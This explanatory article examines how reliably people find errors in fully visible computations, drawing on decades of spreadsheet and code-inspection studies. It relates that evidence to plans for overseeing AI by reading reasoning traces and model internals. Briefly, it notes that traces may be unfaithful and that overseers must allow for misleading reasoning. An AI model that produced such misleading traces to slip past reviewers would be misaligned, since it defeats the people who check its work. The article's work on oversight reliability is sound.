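# How Reliably People Can Audit Fully Visible Computation at Scale

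## What can be inspected in a spreadsheet, a reasoning trace and a neural network

A fully visible computation is one in which every step can be inspected. The most familiar example is a spreadsheet, where clicking on a cell shows its formula. Some AI systems are open in a similar sense. Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and anyone who has a model's files can read every number in it. Some plans for keeping AI under human control depend on people reading this material and noticing when something is wrong. Researchers have studied for decades how well people find errors in fully visible calculations, and much of the evidence comes from spreadsheets and computer programs.

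### A budget with two errors

Someone planning a one-day workshop keeps the budget in six cells.

| Cell | Label | Content | Value on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Venue | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| B2 | Catering | 800 | 800 |
| B3 | Printing | 300 | 300 |
| B4 | Total cost | =SUM(B1:B2) | 2,000 |
| B5 | Ticket income | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B6 | Surplus | =B5-B4 | 1,000 |

The formula in B4 stops one row short, so the total leaves out the printing. The organiser also promised a speaker 500 but never entered it. The real surplus is 200, yet nothing on the screen looks broken. Faulty programs often crash, whereas a faulty spreadsheet usually gives a wrong number. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, call these silent errors.

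Anyone who clicks on B4 can see the wrong range. To understand the cell, a reader has to know that SUM(B1:B2) adds two cells. To check it, the reader has to compare that range with the list of costs above and decide whether it is right. A treasurer can see B4 while scrolling through the sheet, or understand the formula well enough to explain it, without checking it.

The speaker's fee is missing from the sheet, so there is no step to inspect. The treasurer could check all six cells against one another without finding the omission. Someone would find it only by comparing the sheet with something outside it, such as the email containing the promise. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) points out that identifying any error requires an outside standard, either general agreement that something is wrong or a definite test of whether it meets a requirement.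 For B4, the label "Total cost" comes close to being such a standard.

### Counting errors and finds

The error rate is the share of steps that are wrong before anyone inspects them. In the budget, one of the six cells, B4, is wrong, so the error rate is about 17%. B6 also displays a wrong figure, but its formula is correct, and researchers almost always count an error only in the cell where it arises. Real rates are much lower. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average of 3.9% of cells across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone.

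The missing fee is an omission error, meaning that the calculation lacks something it needs, though no visible step is wrong. Omissions are hard to express as a share of cells, but they are too common to leave out of the count. In two experiments that Panko describes, they made up 31% and 53% of all errors, though the wording of the task inflated the second figure.

Suppose the treasurer now inspects the budget and marks cells B4 and B3 as wrong. The treasurer is right about B4, but B3 is a false alarm, a correct step that an inspector marks as wrong. The treasurer remembered an old quote of 350 for the printing, and the invoice confirms 300. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the inspector finds, here one of two, or 50%. After the organiser repairs B4, the sheet shows a surplus of 700, which is still 500 too high because of the missing fee. That fee is now a residual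 error, one that remains after inspection.

The kinds of errors left after people correct their work can differ from the kinds they mostly made. Panko recounts a 1984 study in which Allwood watched students solve mathematical problems and counted 327 errors. As they worked, the students caught 83% of their errors of execution, such as miscalculations, but none of the steps they had skipped. Skipped steps were 9% of the errors the students made and 29% of those left at the end.

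Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors there were. Experimenters can plant, or seed, errors, for example by shortening the range in B4 on purpose. The same error is natural if the organiser wrote the total first and added the printing row later. Seeding makes the count certain but the test somewhat less realistic, since people tend to plant errors that are simple to define. Aurigemma and Panko used natural errors and still knew the count, because students had built the spreadsheets from a written description with only one right solution. Of the 97 errors in the 44 spreadsheets they analysed, 84% were planning errors, meaning the builder had the wrong idea before typing anything. Such errors may not look out of place on the sheet.

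Panko sorts errors into omissions, mechanical errors (slips of typing or pointing) and logic errors (the wrong method, or the wrong formula for it). The error in B4's range is mechanical if the organiser's hand slipped and a logic error if the organiser believed another budget covered the printing. An inspector with only the finished sheet cannot tell which. This is one reason to be careful when comparing studies by error type. *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) finds no accepted classification. Researchers use the term "qualitative errors" for faults that do no harm yet. If B6 had read =B5-2300, it would have given the right answer for the costs on the sheet, but a wrong one as soon as any of those costs changed. Aurigemma and Panko left qualitative errors out of their count.

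### Inspection, testing and audit

Inspection means reading a computation step by step to find all its errors. A tester can ignore the steps, run chosen inputs and compare the outputs with answers known in advance, called an oracle. Suppose a budget adds three costs in cell B4, and a tester sets them to 1, 10 and 100, with 100 for printing. The total should be 111. If B4 returns 11, the missing 100 indicates that the formula omits the printing cost.

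The tester can run that test in a few seconds without reading any formulas. But the repaired sheet passes even though the speaker's fee is still missing, because the tester took the list of costs from the sheet itself. A test can catch an omission only if whoever worked out the expected answer knew the missing item belonged there. Aurigemma and Panko note that for a complex spreadsheet, the only way to get the expected answer may be to build a second spreadsheet.

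An audit ends in an overall judgement of a system. An auditor with 400 workshop budgets might inspect 20, test a few more, and then give an opinion on how far the organisation can rely on all 400, without trying to find every error. Researchers use the word loosely. According to Aurigemma and Panko, most studies of spreadsheet "auditing" were really studies of inspection.

### What a reasoning trace contains

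A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the answer. In the raw output, the trace sits between a pair of markers that vary by model, as the list in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) shows. The trace is mostly ordinary sentences mixed with calculations. Given the organiser's notes and a request for the surplus, a model might write that venue and catering come to 2,000, and that 3,000 less 2,000 leaves 1,000. A reader can inspect those sentences much like the cells of the budget, and would face the same two errors.

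The formula in a spreadsheet cell produces the number shown there, whereas a sentence in a reasoning trace is itself the output of a much larger calculation and may not reflect what produced the model's answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which a trace reflects the process behind the answer. A reader could check every sentence of an unfaithful trace, find them all correct, and still not know why the model answered as it did.

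Traces vary widely in length. *TRACE* (2026) gives averages for eight models, ranging from about 500 tokens in 30 sentences to about 5,200 tokens. Hard problems and high effort settings now produce much longer traces. *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to prove that pieces of code are equivalent, ran general-purpose models at their highest effort. The median attempt, including the final proof, took between 60,800 and 114,000 tokens depending on the model. At the usual estimate of three-quarters of an English word per token, the upper figure is around 85,000 words, the length of a novel, although code and symbols make that conversion rough. Length was not a guide to difficulty. On 21 tasks that a one-line script can prove, the median attempt still took between 36,700 and 71,000 tokens, and no model proved more than half of them.

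A spreadsheet also doesn't change while someone reads it, whereas a model writes a new trace every time it runs, and two traces for the same problem can differ widely in length. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced only the first token of an existing trace and kept the rest of its opening. The length of the reasoning that followed depended on which token they put in. An inspector who reads one trace carefully therefore learns about that run, and can only infer what the next trace will look like.

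### What model internals consist of

A neural network generates text by turning lists of numbers into other lists of numbers, mostly by multiplying and adding. Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the weights and a particular input. The weights resemble the formulas and constants saved in a spreadsheet, and the activations resemble the values that appear once someone types in the inputs.

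Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each token carries a running list of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the MLP term (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the information at each token separately. Almost none of the individual operations are much harder than the sums in the workshop budget, but the numbers have no labels such as "Total cost", and there are a great many of them.

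*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger version, of which 49 billion are used to process each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one number a second, a person would need about 50,000 years to read the DeepSeek model's weights. There are also the activations, which are new for every input. The DeepSeek model has a wider running list than the standard design, but each layer works from a condensed version of 7,168 numbers. Over 61 layers, those inputs alone amount to at least 437,000 numbers per token, or about 44 billion over a trace of 100,000 tokens.

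The developers of the leading closed models don't release the weights, and often don't disclose the size either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) has no parameter counts to list for Anthropic's Claude models, and it estimates the size of closed models from how much factual knowledge they display. Only the developer and those it gives access can see all of a closed model's internals.

Researchers inspect a large network by looking for features rather than by reading its numbers. A feature is a pattern in the activations that they associate with a concept, such as the colour red or words of praise. Barez and colleagues use a demanding definition, in which the feature's activity should predict the concept, and strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the model's behaviour to match. Single neurons, the individual units of the network, would be easier to label, but researchers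 have often found one neuron responding to several apparently unrelated concepts, for reasons that remain unsettled.

Barez and colleagues consider it impractical to inspect features by hand at current model sizes. Software extracts millions of features, and language models write short descriptions of what each seems to represent. A human inspector therefore reads a machine-made account of part of the computation. Some extracted features may play no causal role in the model's behaviour, and a network may also use concepts for which people have no words. All the numbers are visible, but people understand few of them. The computation is also hard to check because people specify how a network learns but not what it should learn, so nobody has specified what most of its inner steps should be.

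### Why spreadsheets are a useful test

Some plans to oversee AI by reading traces or examining internals assume that people who can see a computation will notice what is wrong with it. Barez and colleagues describe a related assumption, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer, as largely untested. The assumption about noticing errors has been tested many times with spreadsheets, which favour the inspector. Someone who opens a spreadsheet's cells can see everything important, and the formulas are the computation itself, so there is no question of whether they represent it faithfully. Most of the steps are arithmetic that the inspector learned at school. Experimenters can also know the right answer, so they can measure how much people notice. Across nine experiments that Panko pools, the average detection rate was 60%.

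Spreadsheets are an imperfect comparison for reasoning traces. An organiser who forgets a fee is not trying to fool the treasurer, whereas people overseeing an AI system have to allow for misleading reasoning. Some readers may also find a trace's plain sentences easier to follow than nested formulas. But spreadsheets do not seem unusually prone to error. In four large collections of software inspections, programmers had made errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines, close to the figure for spreadsheet cells, and Panko attributes the similarity to human cognition rather than to the tool.

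Working spreadsheets also pose a modest problem of scale. Investigators' files from the collapsed energy company Enron include 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas, which contain 20,277,835 formula cells in total, or about 2,200 each. Researchers found 65,806 spreadsheets on the servers of two other organisations, with an average of more than 4,000 formulas each. Many of those formulas are copied from neighbouring cells, which reduces the reading, but a copied formula can also be wrong.

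## How many errors people find in spreadsheets

In most experiments on spreadsheet inspection, people found between half and three quarters of the errors. Experienced users in one experiment found little more than a third.

### The main experiments

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), Galletta, Abraham and colleagues gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. The participants missed almost half of the errors, which the researchers described as simple and conspicuous.

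In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), students who could consult a spreadsheet's formulas did no better at finding errors than those who couldn't. This result bears on one possible explanation for missed errors, which is that people normally see a spreadsheet's results rather than its formulas. The study gave 113 MBA students a one-page spreadsheet with eight errors, in one of five formats. Some students worked on paper and others on a screen, and within each group some could consult the formulas while others had only the final numbers. A fifth group received a printout with each formula in small type beneath its value. Students with paper found more errors than students with only a screen, but took longer.

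That last result suggests that having access to a computation should not be treated as having checked it. However, the result comes from only eight errors on one page, and the researchers did not track which cells each student examined, so it is unclear whether the students read the faulty formulas and accepted them or never read them.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) took steps to stop people from rushing. Sixty undergraduates each worked alone to inspect a spreadsheet containing eight errors, then met in 20 teams of three to inspect it again. The teams' lists were longer than the individual ones only because members pooled the errors they had already found. No team found an error that all its members had missed alone, and one team dropped an error that a member had found.

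In an experiment published in 2006, Howe and Simkin had 228 students search a larger workbook for 43 errors. For *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), Bishop and McDaid gave a slightly altered version of the workbook to 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students. Its three sheets calculated a payroll, office expenses and a five-year projection. Participants corrected errors directly in the workbook while a program recorded which cells they selected.

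For a 2004 master's thesis, Anderson asked 65 people, who had used spreadsheets for an average of 6.8 years, to look for 15 planted errors in a simulation of Excel. Aurigemma and Panko, who report Anderson's results, ran their own experiment, in which inspectors looked for errors that students had made when building income statements. Each inspector received one spreadsheet and knew only that it might contain errors.

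| Experiment | Inspectors | Errors | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues, 1993 | 30 accountants and 30 MBA students | Up to 12, seeded | 55% |
| Galletta and colleagues, 1996 | 113 MBA students | 8, seeded | About 50% |
| Panko, 1999 | 60 undergraduates | 8, seeded | 63% alone, 83% in teams |
| Anderson, 2004 | 65 experienced users | 15, seeded | 37% |
| Howe and Simkin, 2006 | 228 students | 43, seeded | 67% |
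| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 13 professionals and 34 students | 42, seeded | 72% and 58% |
| Aurigemma and Panko, 2010 | Students with one spreadsheet each | 97, natural | 56% |

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) gives a pooled detection rate of 63% for seeded errors across eight experiments with 982 participants, close to the 60% in Panko's later pool of nine. Individuals did worse in an experiment by Panko and Halverson, described in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008). They found only a third of the errors, while groups found two thirds. Someone planning an inspection could take 60% as a first guess for one careful person checking a small spreadsheet, but the guess could be badly wrong for a particular kind of error.

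### Which errors people miss

Anderson's results show how much detection can vary within a single spreadsheet.

| Planted error | Share of inspectors who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% |
| Range is incorrect | 57% |
| Sum counts additional cells | 57% |
| Operations happen in the wrong order | 57% |
| Typing error in a formula: 25 instead of C25 | 55% |
| Range is incomplete | 52% |
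| COUNTIF error, first case | 51% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Formula sums values that it should not | 17% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| COUNTIF error, second case | 8% |
| VLOOKUP error | 6% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% |

Four in ten inspectors missed even the most visible errors, and nobody found all 15. A number stored as text can look exactly like any other number on the screen, but a SUM that includes its cell will ignore it. The VLOOKUP error was hard to find because a reader has to know how that function searches a table before judging whether a formula uses it properly. Unfamiliarity with a function does not fully explain the misses, however, since about half the inspectors found one error involving COUNTIF, which counts the cells that meet a condition, and fewer than a tenth found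 the other. The table includes only one or two examples of each type, so it is better evidence about these 15 errors than about types of error in general.

Anderson's inspectors did best on an omission, as the top row shows, which seems to contradict Panko (2008). *Thinking is Bad* gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for typing and pointing slips, 40% to 60% for faulty formulas, and approximately zero for errors in the overall model, including omissions. Anderson and Panko probably mean different things by "omission". A formula that leaves out one variable can look incomplete beside the cells it should use, as the total in the workshop budget did when it left out the printing cost. Panko means something missing from the whole model, like the speaker's fee.

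The disagreement about slips is harder to explain. Only 55% of Anderson's inspectors noticed 25 in place of C25, and 32% noticed the mistyped data. Bishop and McDaid's participants corrected 63% to 68% of data entry errors, also well short of 85%. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) claims more narrowly that detection approaches 90% only for typing and pointing errors in short formulas. Detection was far lower for logic errors, omissions and slips in long formulas, so a rate near 90% looks like a best case.

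Natural errors show a similar gradient. Aurigemma and Panko's inspectors found 11 of 16 execution errors, where the builder had the right plan and entered it wrongly, or 69%. They found 39 of 81 planning errors, or 48%. (The remaining four of their 54 finds have no category.)

Omissions can also be the only errors in a spreadsheet. Brown and Gould had nine experienced developers build 27 spreadsheets for a study published in 1987. Panko reports in the 2016 review that 44% of the spreadsheets had errors when the researchers ignored omissions and 63% when they counted them, a difference of about five spreadsheets.

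### Why the averages differ

The average share of errors that people find depends partly on which errors the experimenter plants. Inspectors in Anderson's study found 37% on average, but the mean would have been 44% without the three errors that fewer than a tenth of inspectors found. If the study had planted only incomplete ranges and misplaced references, the same people might have found 50%.

Instructions also affect how many errors people find. Howe and Simkin told their students that there might be spelling and other clerical errors, and the students found 66% of them. In Bishop and McDaid's study, professionals corrected 17% of clerical errors and students 11%. Most of the professionals considered such errors irrelevant. Excluding the four clerical errors raises the professionals' overall rate from 72% to 77% and the students' from 58% to 63%.

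Howe and Simkin's overall figure of 67% calls for some caution. Besides the clerical errors, their students found 72% of data entry errors, 60% of violations of company rules (such as overtime pay for an employee who was not eligible) and 54% of formula errors. More than half of the errors in Bishop and McDaid's version of the spreadsheet were formula errors. If the original had a similar mix, the four rates, including the one for clerical errors, would average about 61%. Either the mix differed more than Bishop and McDaid's description suggests, or Howe and Simkin calculated the average differently.

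Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Bishop and McDaid counted the errors people corrected, which can be fewer than the errors they noticed. One formula on their projection sheet referred to the wrong cell on another sheet. Of the professionals, 38% corrected it and another 46% noticed it but replaced it with another error. Counting detections instead would have given a score of 84% for this error. The lower figure is the useful one for anyone relying on the spreadsheet, because a wrong correction still leaves a wrong number.

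A detection rate also leaves out false alarms, so an inspector who marked every cell as wrong would score 100%. In the 1996 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, students given a printout with formulas under the values did not find more errors, but they seemed to mark fewer correct items as wrong.

Seeding, or planting errors for people to find, is a more general threat to these results. Aurigemma and Panko argue that a realistic set of planted errors has to reflect how common each type is and how easily people see it, and that earlier spreadsheet studies did not meet that standard. Anderson's sheet, for example, contained few errors that required knowledge of the business, and little missing logic. They also cite research on software, where seeding has given good estimates of the number of easy errors left in a program but poor estimates of the number of difficult ones.

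Inspectors found 56% of natural errors, which is in the middle of the results for seeded errors, so seeded experiments may not overstate detection rates as much as one would expect. But the 56% comes from one small accounting exercise, and nobody gave the same inspectors both kinds of error in comparable spreadsheets. The inspectors had also taken the same introductory course as the people who built the sheets, in a later semester. Inspectors who know less about a spreadsheet's subject might find fewer planning errors.

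*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) describes a trial in which language models looked for 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, while the weakest models found four, and models have improved a great deal since then. Finding all 12 does not show that a model, or a person, would notice a cost that someone forgot to enter.

### What experience changed

In Bishop and McDaid's experiment (*Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis*, 2008), professionals did better than students and worked faster, averaging 28 minutes rather than 36. They corrected 79% of formula errors, compared with 63% for students, and 85% of rule violations, compared with 65%. The differences for formula errors and rule violations were statistically significant, but those for data entry and clerical errors were not. Only 13 professionals took part, and they had no time limit, whereas the students worked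 in a 60-minute class.

Professionals may have corrected more errors partly because they looked at more of the spreadsheet. The share of cells participants inspected accounted for about 62% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. The researchers counted a cell as inspected if someone selected it for more than 0.3 seconds or edited it. Correcting a cell therefore also counted as inspecting it, which would strengthen the relationship somewhat. Both groups tended to check the first cell in a run of equivalent formulas and pay less attention to the rest, students more so than professionals.

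The professionals' advantage reversed on one formula, which compared spending with a limit of 7,000 although instructions on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic so easily that they did not look closely at the number. But 38% of the 13 professionals is five people, so chance could account for the difference.

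The earlier experiment with accountants and MBA students separated knowledge of the subject from knowledge of spreadsheets. Each raised the overall detection rate, and people with both found the most errors in the least time. Accountants were better at finding accounting errors. Spreadsheet experts worked faster than novices but were no better at finding errors in formulas. Panko's 2016 review reports that spreadsheet experience had no effect on the number of errors found, which is a stronger claim than Galletta and colleagues make. Participants rated their own spreadsheet expertise, and Bishop and McDaid suspect that this is why the two studies' results differ.

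Purser and Chadwick (2008), in *Does an awareness of differing types of spreadsheet errors aid end-users*, ran two online exercises with professionals and students, and gave them a classification of errors before the second. Experienced users found far more errors than novices. With the classification, people found more qualitative errors, which do no harm yet. But Powell and colleagues point out that they found fewer errors that already made a number wrong. The classification may only have shifted their attention from one kind of error to the other.

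Practice at finding errors is different from years of using spreadsheets. *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection* (Teo and Lee-Partridge, 2001) found that detection depended on the type of error, its prominence, and whether people had practised looking for errors. According to Powell and colleagues, practice improved detection of logic errors and omissions more than detection of mechanical errors. That is encouraging, because people tend to miss logic errors and omissions. Most of the other laboratory studies did not train participants to look for errors, so their averages are for untrained inspection.

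### Comparison with proofreading and software inspection

People also miss many errors in ordinary text. Panko's 2016 review reports that readers find 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones, with much lower rates for long words and difficult material. Proofreaders find about 70% of misspellings that produce a different real word, such as "love" for "live", and a higher share of those that produce a non-word. A real-word misspelling resembles a formula that works but refers to the wrong cell, because the reader has to know what the writer meant to notice either one.

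Panko's papers give conflicting figures for the share of errors that programmers find when they inspect code alone. The 2016 review gives 20% to 40% and cites seven publications from 1978 to 1997 by Myers, Basili and Selby, Porter, Johnson and others. *Thinking is Bad* gives 40% to 60% and refers to Panko's own earlier work. Aurigemma and Panko repeated the higher range in 2010, citing another of Panko's papers, on spreadsheet testing. In 1996, Panko and Sprague put the figure at about half, citing Myers, Selby and Tjahjono, who all wrote or co-wrote publications that the 2016 review cites for the lower range.

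The same researchers' experiments seem to have supported different summaries at different times, so the conflict doesn't come simply from two separate bodies of research. The lower range is better sourced because readers can trace it to particular experiments, whereas the higher one leads first to Panko's own summaries. On either range, people inspecting spreadsheets do at least as well as programmers inspecting code alone, so there is little reason to blame spreadsheets for the errors people miss.

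### Errors in working spreadsheets

Panko usually estimates that people make errors in 1% to 5% of the cells or lines of code they write. One experiment found a rate as high as 17% of cells, but it covered only formulas linking one sheet to another, where mistakes are common. On a deliberately simple task, Panko and Sprague found errors in 2.2% of cells built by undergraduates, 2.1% of those built by MBA students with little experience, and 1.1% of those built by MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience. Panko reports that the groups did not differ significantly, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

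All these tasks were small. Powell and colleagues warn against applying laboratory error rates to working spreadsheets, which are typically larger, often have several authors and stay in use for a long time. Repeated use gives people more chances to notice mistakes and to make new ones. In an experiment by Teo and Tan, students built a spreadsheet and later changed some of its assumptions. During the second exercise, they corrected 39% of their mechanical errors and 30% of their logic and omission errors, but introduced many new errors of all three kinds.

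Evidence from working spreadsheets comes mainly from paid auditors. Panko's 2016 review collects inspections of 85 spreadsheets, 75 of which were examined by commercial firms. Most inspections took several days, and the inspectors found errors in 94% of the 85 spreadsheets. This figure may not hold for ordinary office spreadsheets, because clients presumably pay for an audit when a spreadsheet is large or important, and a large spreadsheet has more places for an error.

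Powell and colleagues examined the sources behind an almost identical set of 88 spreadsheets. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most said little or nothing about how they defined an error or searched for it. The largest group was 30 financial models that a consulting firm reviewed. Its auditors recorded "issues" in first versions of the models to discuss with the developers, who then revised those versions an average of six times. Without those 30 models, Panko's figure falls only from 94% to about 91%. The average error rate per cell is much less certain, because the same 30 models make up 70% of its sample.

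Other collections of audits show different error rates. Panko's 2000 review, which includes older audits, found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets. Most of those spreadsheets came from a British tax authority, which counted only errors large enough to require an additional tax payment. Aurigemma and Panko's 2014 paper reports errors in 84% of 163 spreadsheets inspected since 1995. Powell and colleagues do not think the evidence supports a reliable figure, but they found no study of actual spreadsheets in which errors were rare. In a separate project, they audited 50 working spreadsheets and, according to Bishop and McDaid, found errors in 94%.

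Not all spreadsheet errors are serious. Clermont and colleagues audited three large workbooks and found problems in 1,832 cells, or 3% of those examined. Only 241 cells, about 0.4% of those examined, contained quantitative errors, and the auditors saw no result wrong enough to have badly hurt the company. Consultants whom Panko interviewed in 2003 thought that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors, but the accounting firm KPMG reported "major" errors in 91% of the 22 spreadsheets it inspected. These two figures can't be reconciled without a shared definition of "serious" or "major".

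### Whether spreadsheet errors spoil decisions

A spreadsheet error does damage only if someone acts on it without correcting for it. For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making* (2005), Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts in companies, charities and government. All but one had come across errors in spreadsheets. Of the 44 whose answers the researchers could classify, 25 thought errors were a significant threat to decisions, 10 used spreadsheets to inform decisions but were not particularly worried, and 9 did not use them very directly for decisions.

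Some managers were less worried, partly because many of their spreadsheets described a situation, such as the size of a proposed investment, without recommending what to do about it. People combined those figures with their own knowledge of the business and often made a decision gradually over months. Almost everyone also checked whether the final figures seemed reasonable, which the researchers call a "sniff test".

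That test can catch an absurd result, but it misses plausible errors. The workshop organiser would have no reason to doubt a surplus of 700 when the real figure was 200. One analyst told the interviewers about a formula that pointed to a blank cell, which removed a large part of an analysis. The mistake was worth several million dollars and had passed many sniff tests before the analyst found it, by luck, on the night of a presentation to the board. A large charity relied for several years on a faulty worksheet that affected about $10 million of contracts.

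Interviews like these may understate the harm, because managers can describe only the errors they learned about. The interviewees were the researchers' contacts or people those contacts recommended, so the 25 in 44 is not an estimate for organisations in general. The study still strongly suggests that some spreadsheet errors don't lead to bad decisions and that people don't reliably catch the errors that matter.

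Important spreadsheets do not necessarily get more careful checks, and at least eight of the people interviewed described the opposite. Senior executives sometimes did a one-off analysis for an important decision without asking anyone to review it. Confidential spreadsheets had few possible reviewers, and urgent decisions left little time for review. In some cases, a spreadsheet's results took effect without anyone checking them first. At a health insurer, someone changed the unit for counting pills in a database but not in the spreadsheet that used it, so the company automatically paid out too much.

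## Calculating what an inspection leaves undetected

If 2% of the cells in a spreadsheet are wrong and an inspection finds 60% of those errors, whether the inspection is adequate depends largely on how many cells feed into the figure that someone will use.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a result depends on n steps, and each step has the same chance e of being wrong, whatever happens in the others. One step is right with probability 1 − e, two steps are both right with probability (1 − e)², and all n are right with probability (1 − e)^n. If any wrong step spoils the result, the chance of a wrong result is

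1 − (1 − e)^n

Suppose a computation has 100 steps and an error rate of 2% per step, which is within Panko's usual range. Since 0.98^100 is about 0.13, the result has an 87% chance of being wrong. With 25 steps the chance is 40%.

An inspector who finds a share d of the errors and repairs those correctly lowers the error rate from e to e(1 − d). After k independent inspections, the rate is e(1 − d)^k. The table shows the resulting rates when each inspection finds 60% of the errors present.

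| Inspections | Error rate left | Chance that a 100-step result is wrong | Chance that a 1,000-step result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.32% | 27% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.128% | 12% | 72% |
| 4 | 0.051% | 5% | 40% |

These figures are illustrative, and real spreadsheets can be better or worse than they suggest. Two errors can cancel out, and some errors are too small to matter. A builder with one wrong idea may also make several related errors in the same spreadsheet, so more of the other spreadsheets are error-free than the formula predicts. On the other hand, n is the number of steps present, so the formula doesn't account for omissions, and inspectors sometimes replace one error with another.

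Panko plots the same kind of curve for 25 and 100 dependent cells, and argues that even an error rate ten times lower would be unacceptable to a company. At that lower rate, 0.2%, a 100-step result would still be wrong 18% of the time. Panko also considers the curves consistent with the high share of audited spreadsheets that contained errors. This is weak support for the curves, because a spreadsheet can contain an error and still have a correct main result.

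### What extra inspectors add

The lower rows of the table are too optimistic. They rely on each new inspector finding 60% of the remaining errors, but the errors left after one inspection tend to be harder to find.

Anderson's experiment gives a separate detection rate for each of 15 planted errors, so the difference can be estimated. If an error has detection rate p, k independent inspectors all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The right-hand column below averages this probability over the 15 errors. The middle column applies the average detection rate of 36.5% to every error.

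| Independent inspectors | Share found, using the average rate | Share found, using each error's own rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | 74% | 66% |
| 10 | 99% | 85% |

When some errors are harder to detect than others, a calculation based on the average detection rate overestimates the share of errors that multiple inspectors will find. For two inspectors, the share that both miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the detection rates across errors, so the overestimate equals that variance.

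Ten inspectors would miss about two of Anderson's 15 errors, nearly always from among the five hardest. The group would have an 18% chance of catching the Year 2000 date problem, which only 2% of people noticed. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150 inspectors. If a 100-step calculation started with an error rate of 2% per step and the same mix of difficulty, its result would still be wrong about 25% of the time after ten inspections, rather than the 2% implied by the average detection rate. Anderson's mix is not typical of working spreadsheets, so these numbers are also illustrations.

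Real inspectors show a similar shortfall. In Panko's 1999 experiment, individuals found 63% of the errors. If all errors were equally hard to find and inspectors worked independently, three inspectors would together find 95% (1 − 0.37³ ≈ 0.95). The teams of three found 83%.

Anderson's rates come from 65 people, and a particular team may be less varied. The 6% who found the VLOOKUP error were perhaps those who knew the function well. Ten inspectors drawn at random from a similar group would have a 46% chance of including someone who finds the error, but ten colleagues who never use VLOOKUP might have almost no chance.

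People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. The students were told not to discuss the work. In 1984 they ran each program on a million random test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed, but several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On some tests, eight programs failed. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers. The experiment studied people writing programs, not inspecting them, but an inspector who finds a part of the problem confusing could easily overlook the errors that others made there.

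Language models that judge text also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how much with this formula:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective number of about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The effective number measures the value of a panel's combined vote, so it can't simply replace k in the calculation of missed errors.

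Choosing more varied models may reduce shared errors, but only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between models that are individually more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

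### Estimating remaining errors by seeding

All these calculations need a detection rate, which an ordinary inspection does not supply. An inspector who reports 12 errors may have found most of 15 or fewer than half of 30. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) explain in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* that one inspector's counts depend only on the number of defects multiplied by the detection rate, so no analysis of those counts can separate the two.

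Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a way around this in 1972. Someone plants a known number of errors, and an inspector who does not know which they are searches for errors of every kind. The share of planted errors that the inspector finds serves as an estimate of the detection rate for natural ones:

natural errors ≈ natural errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

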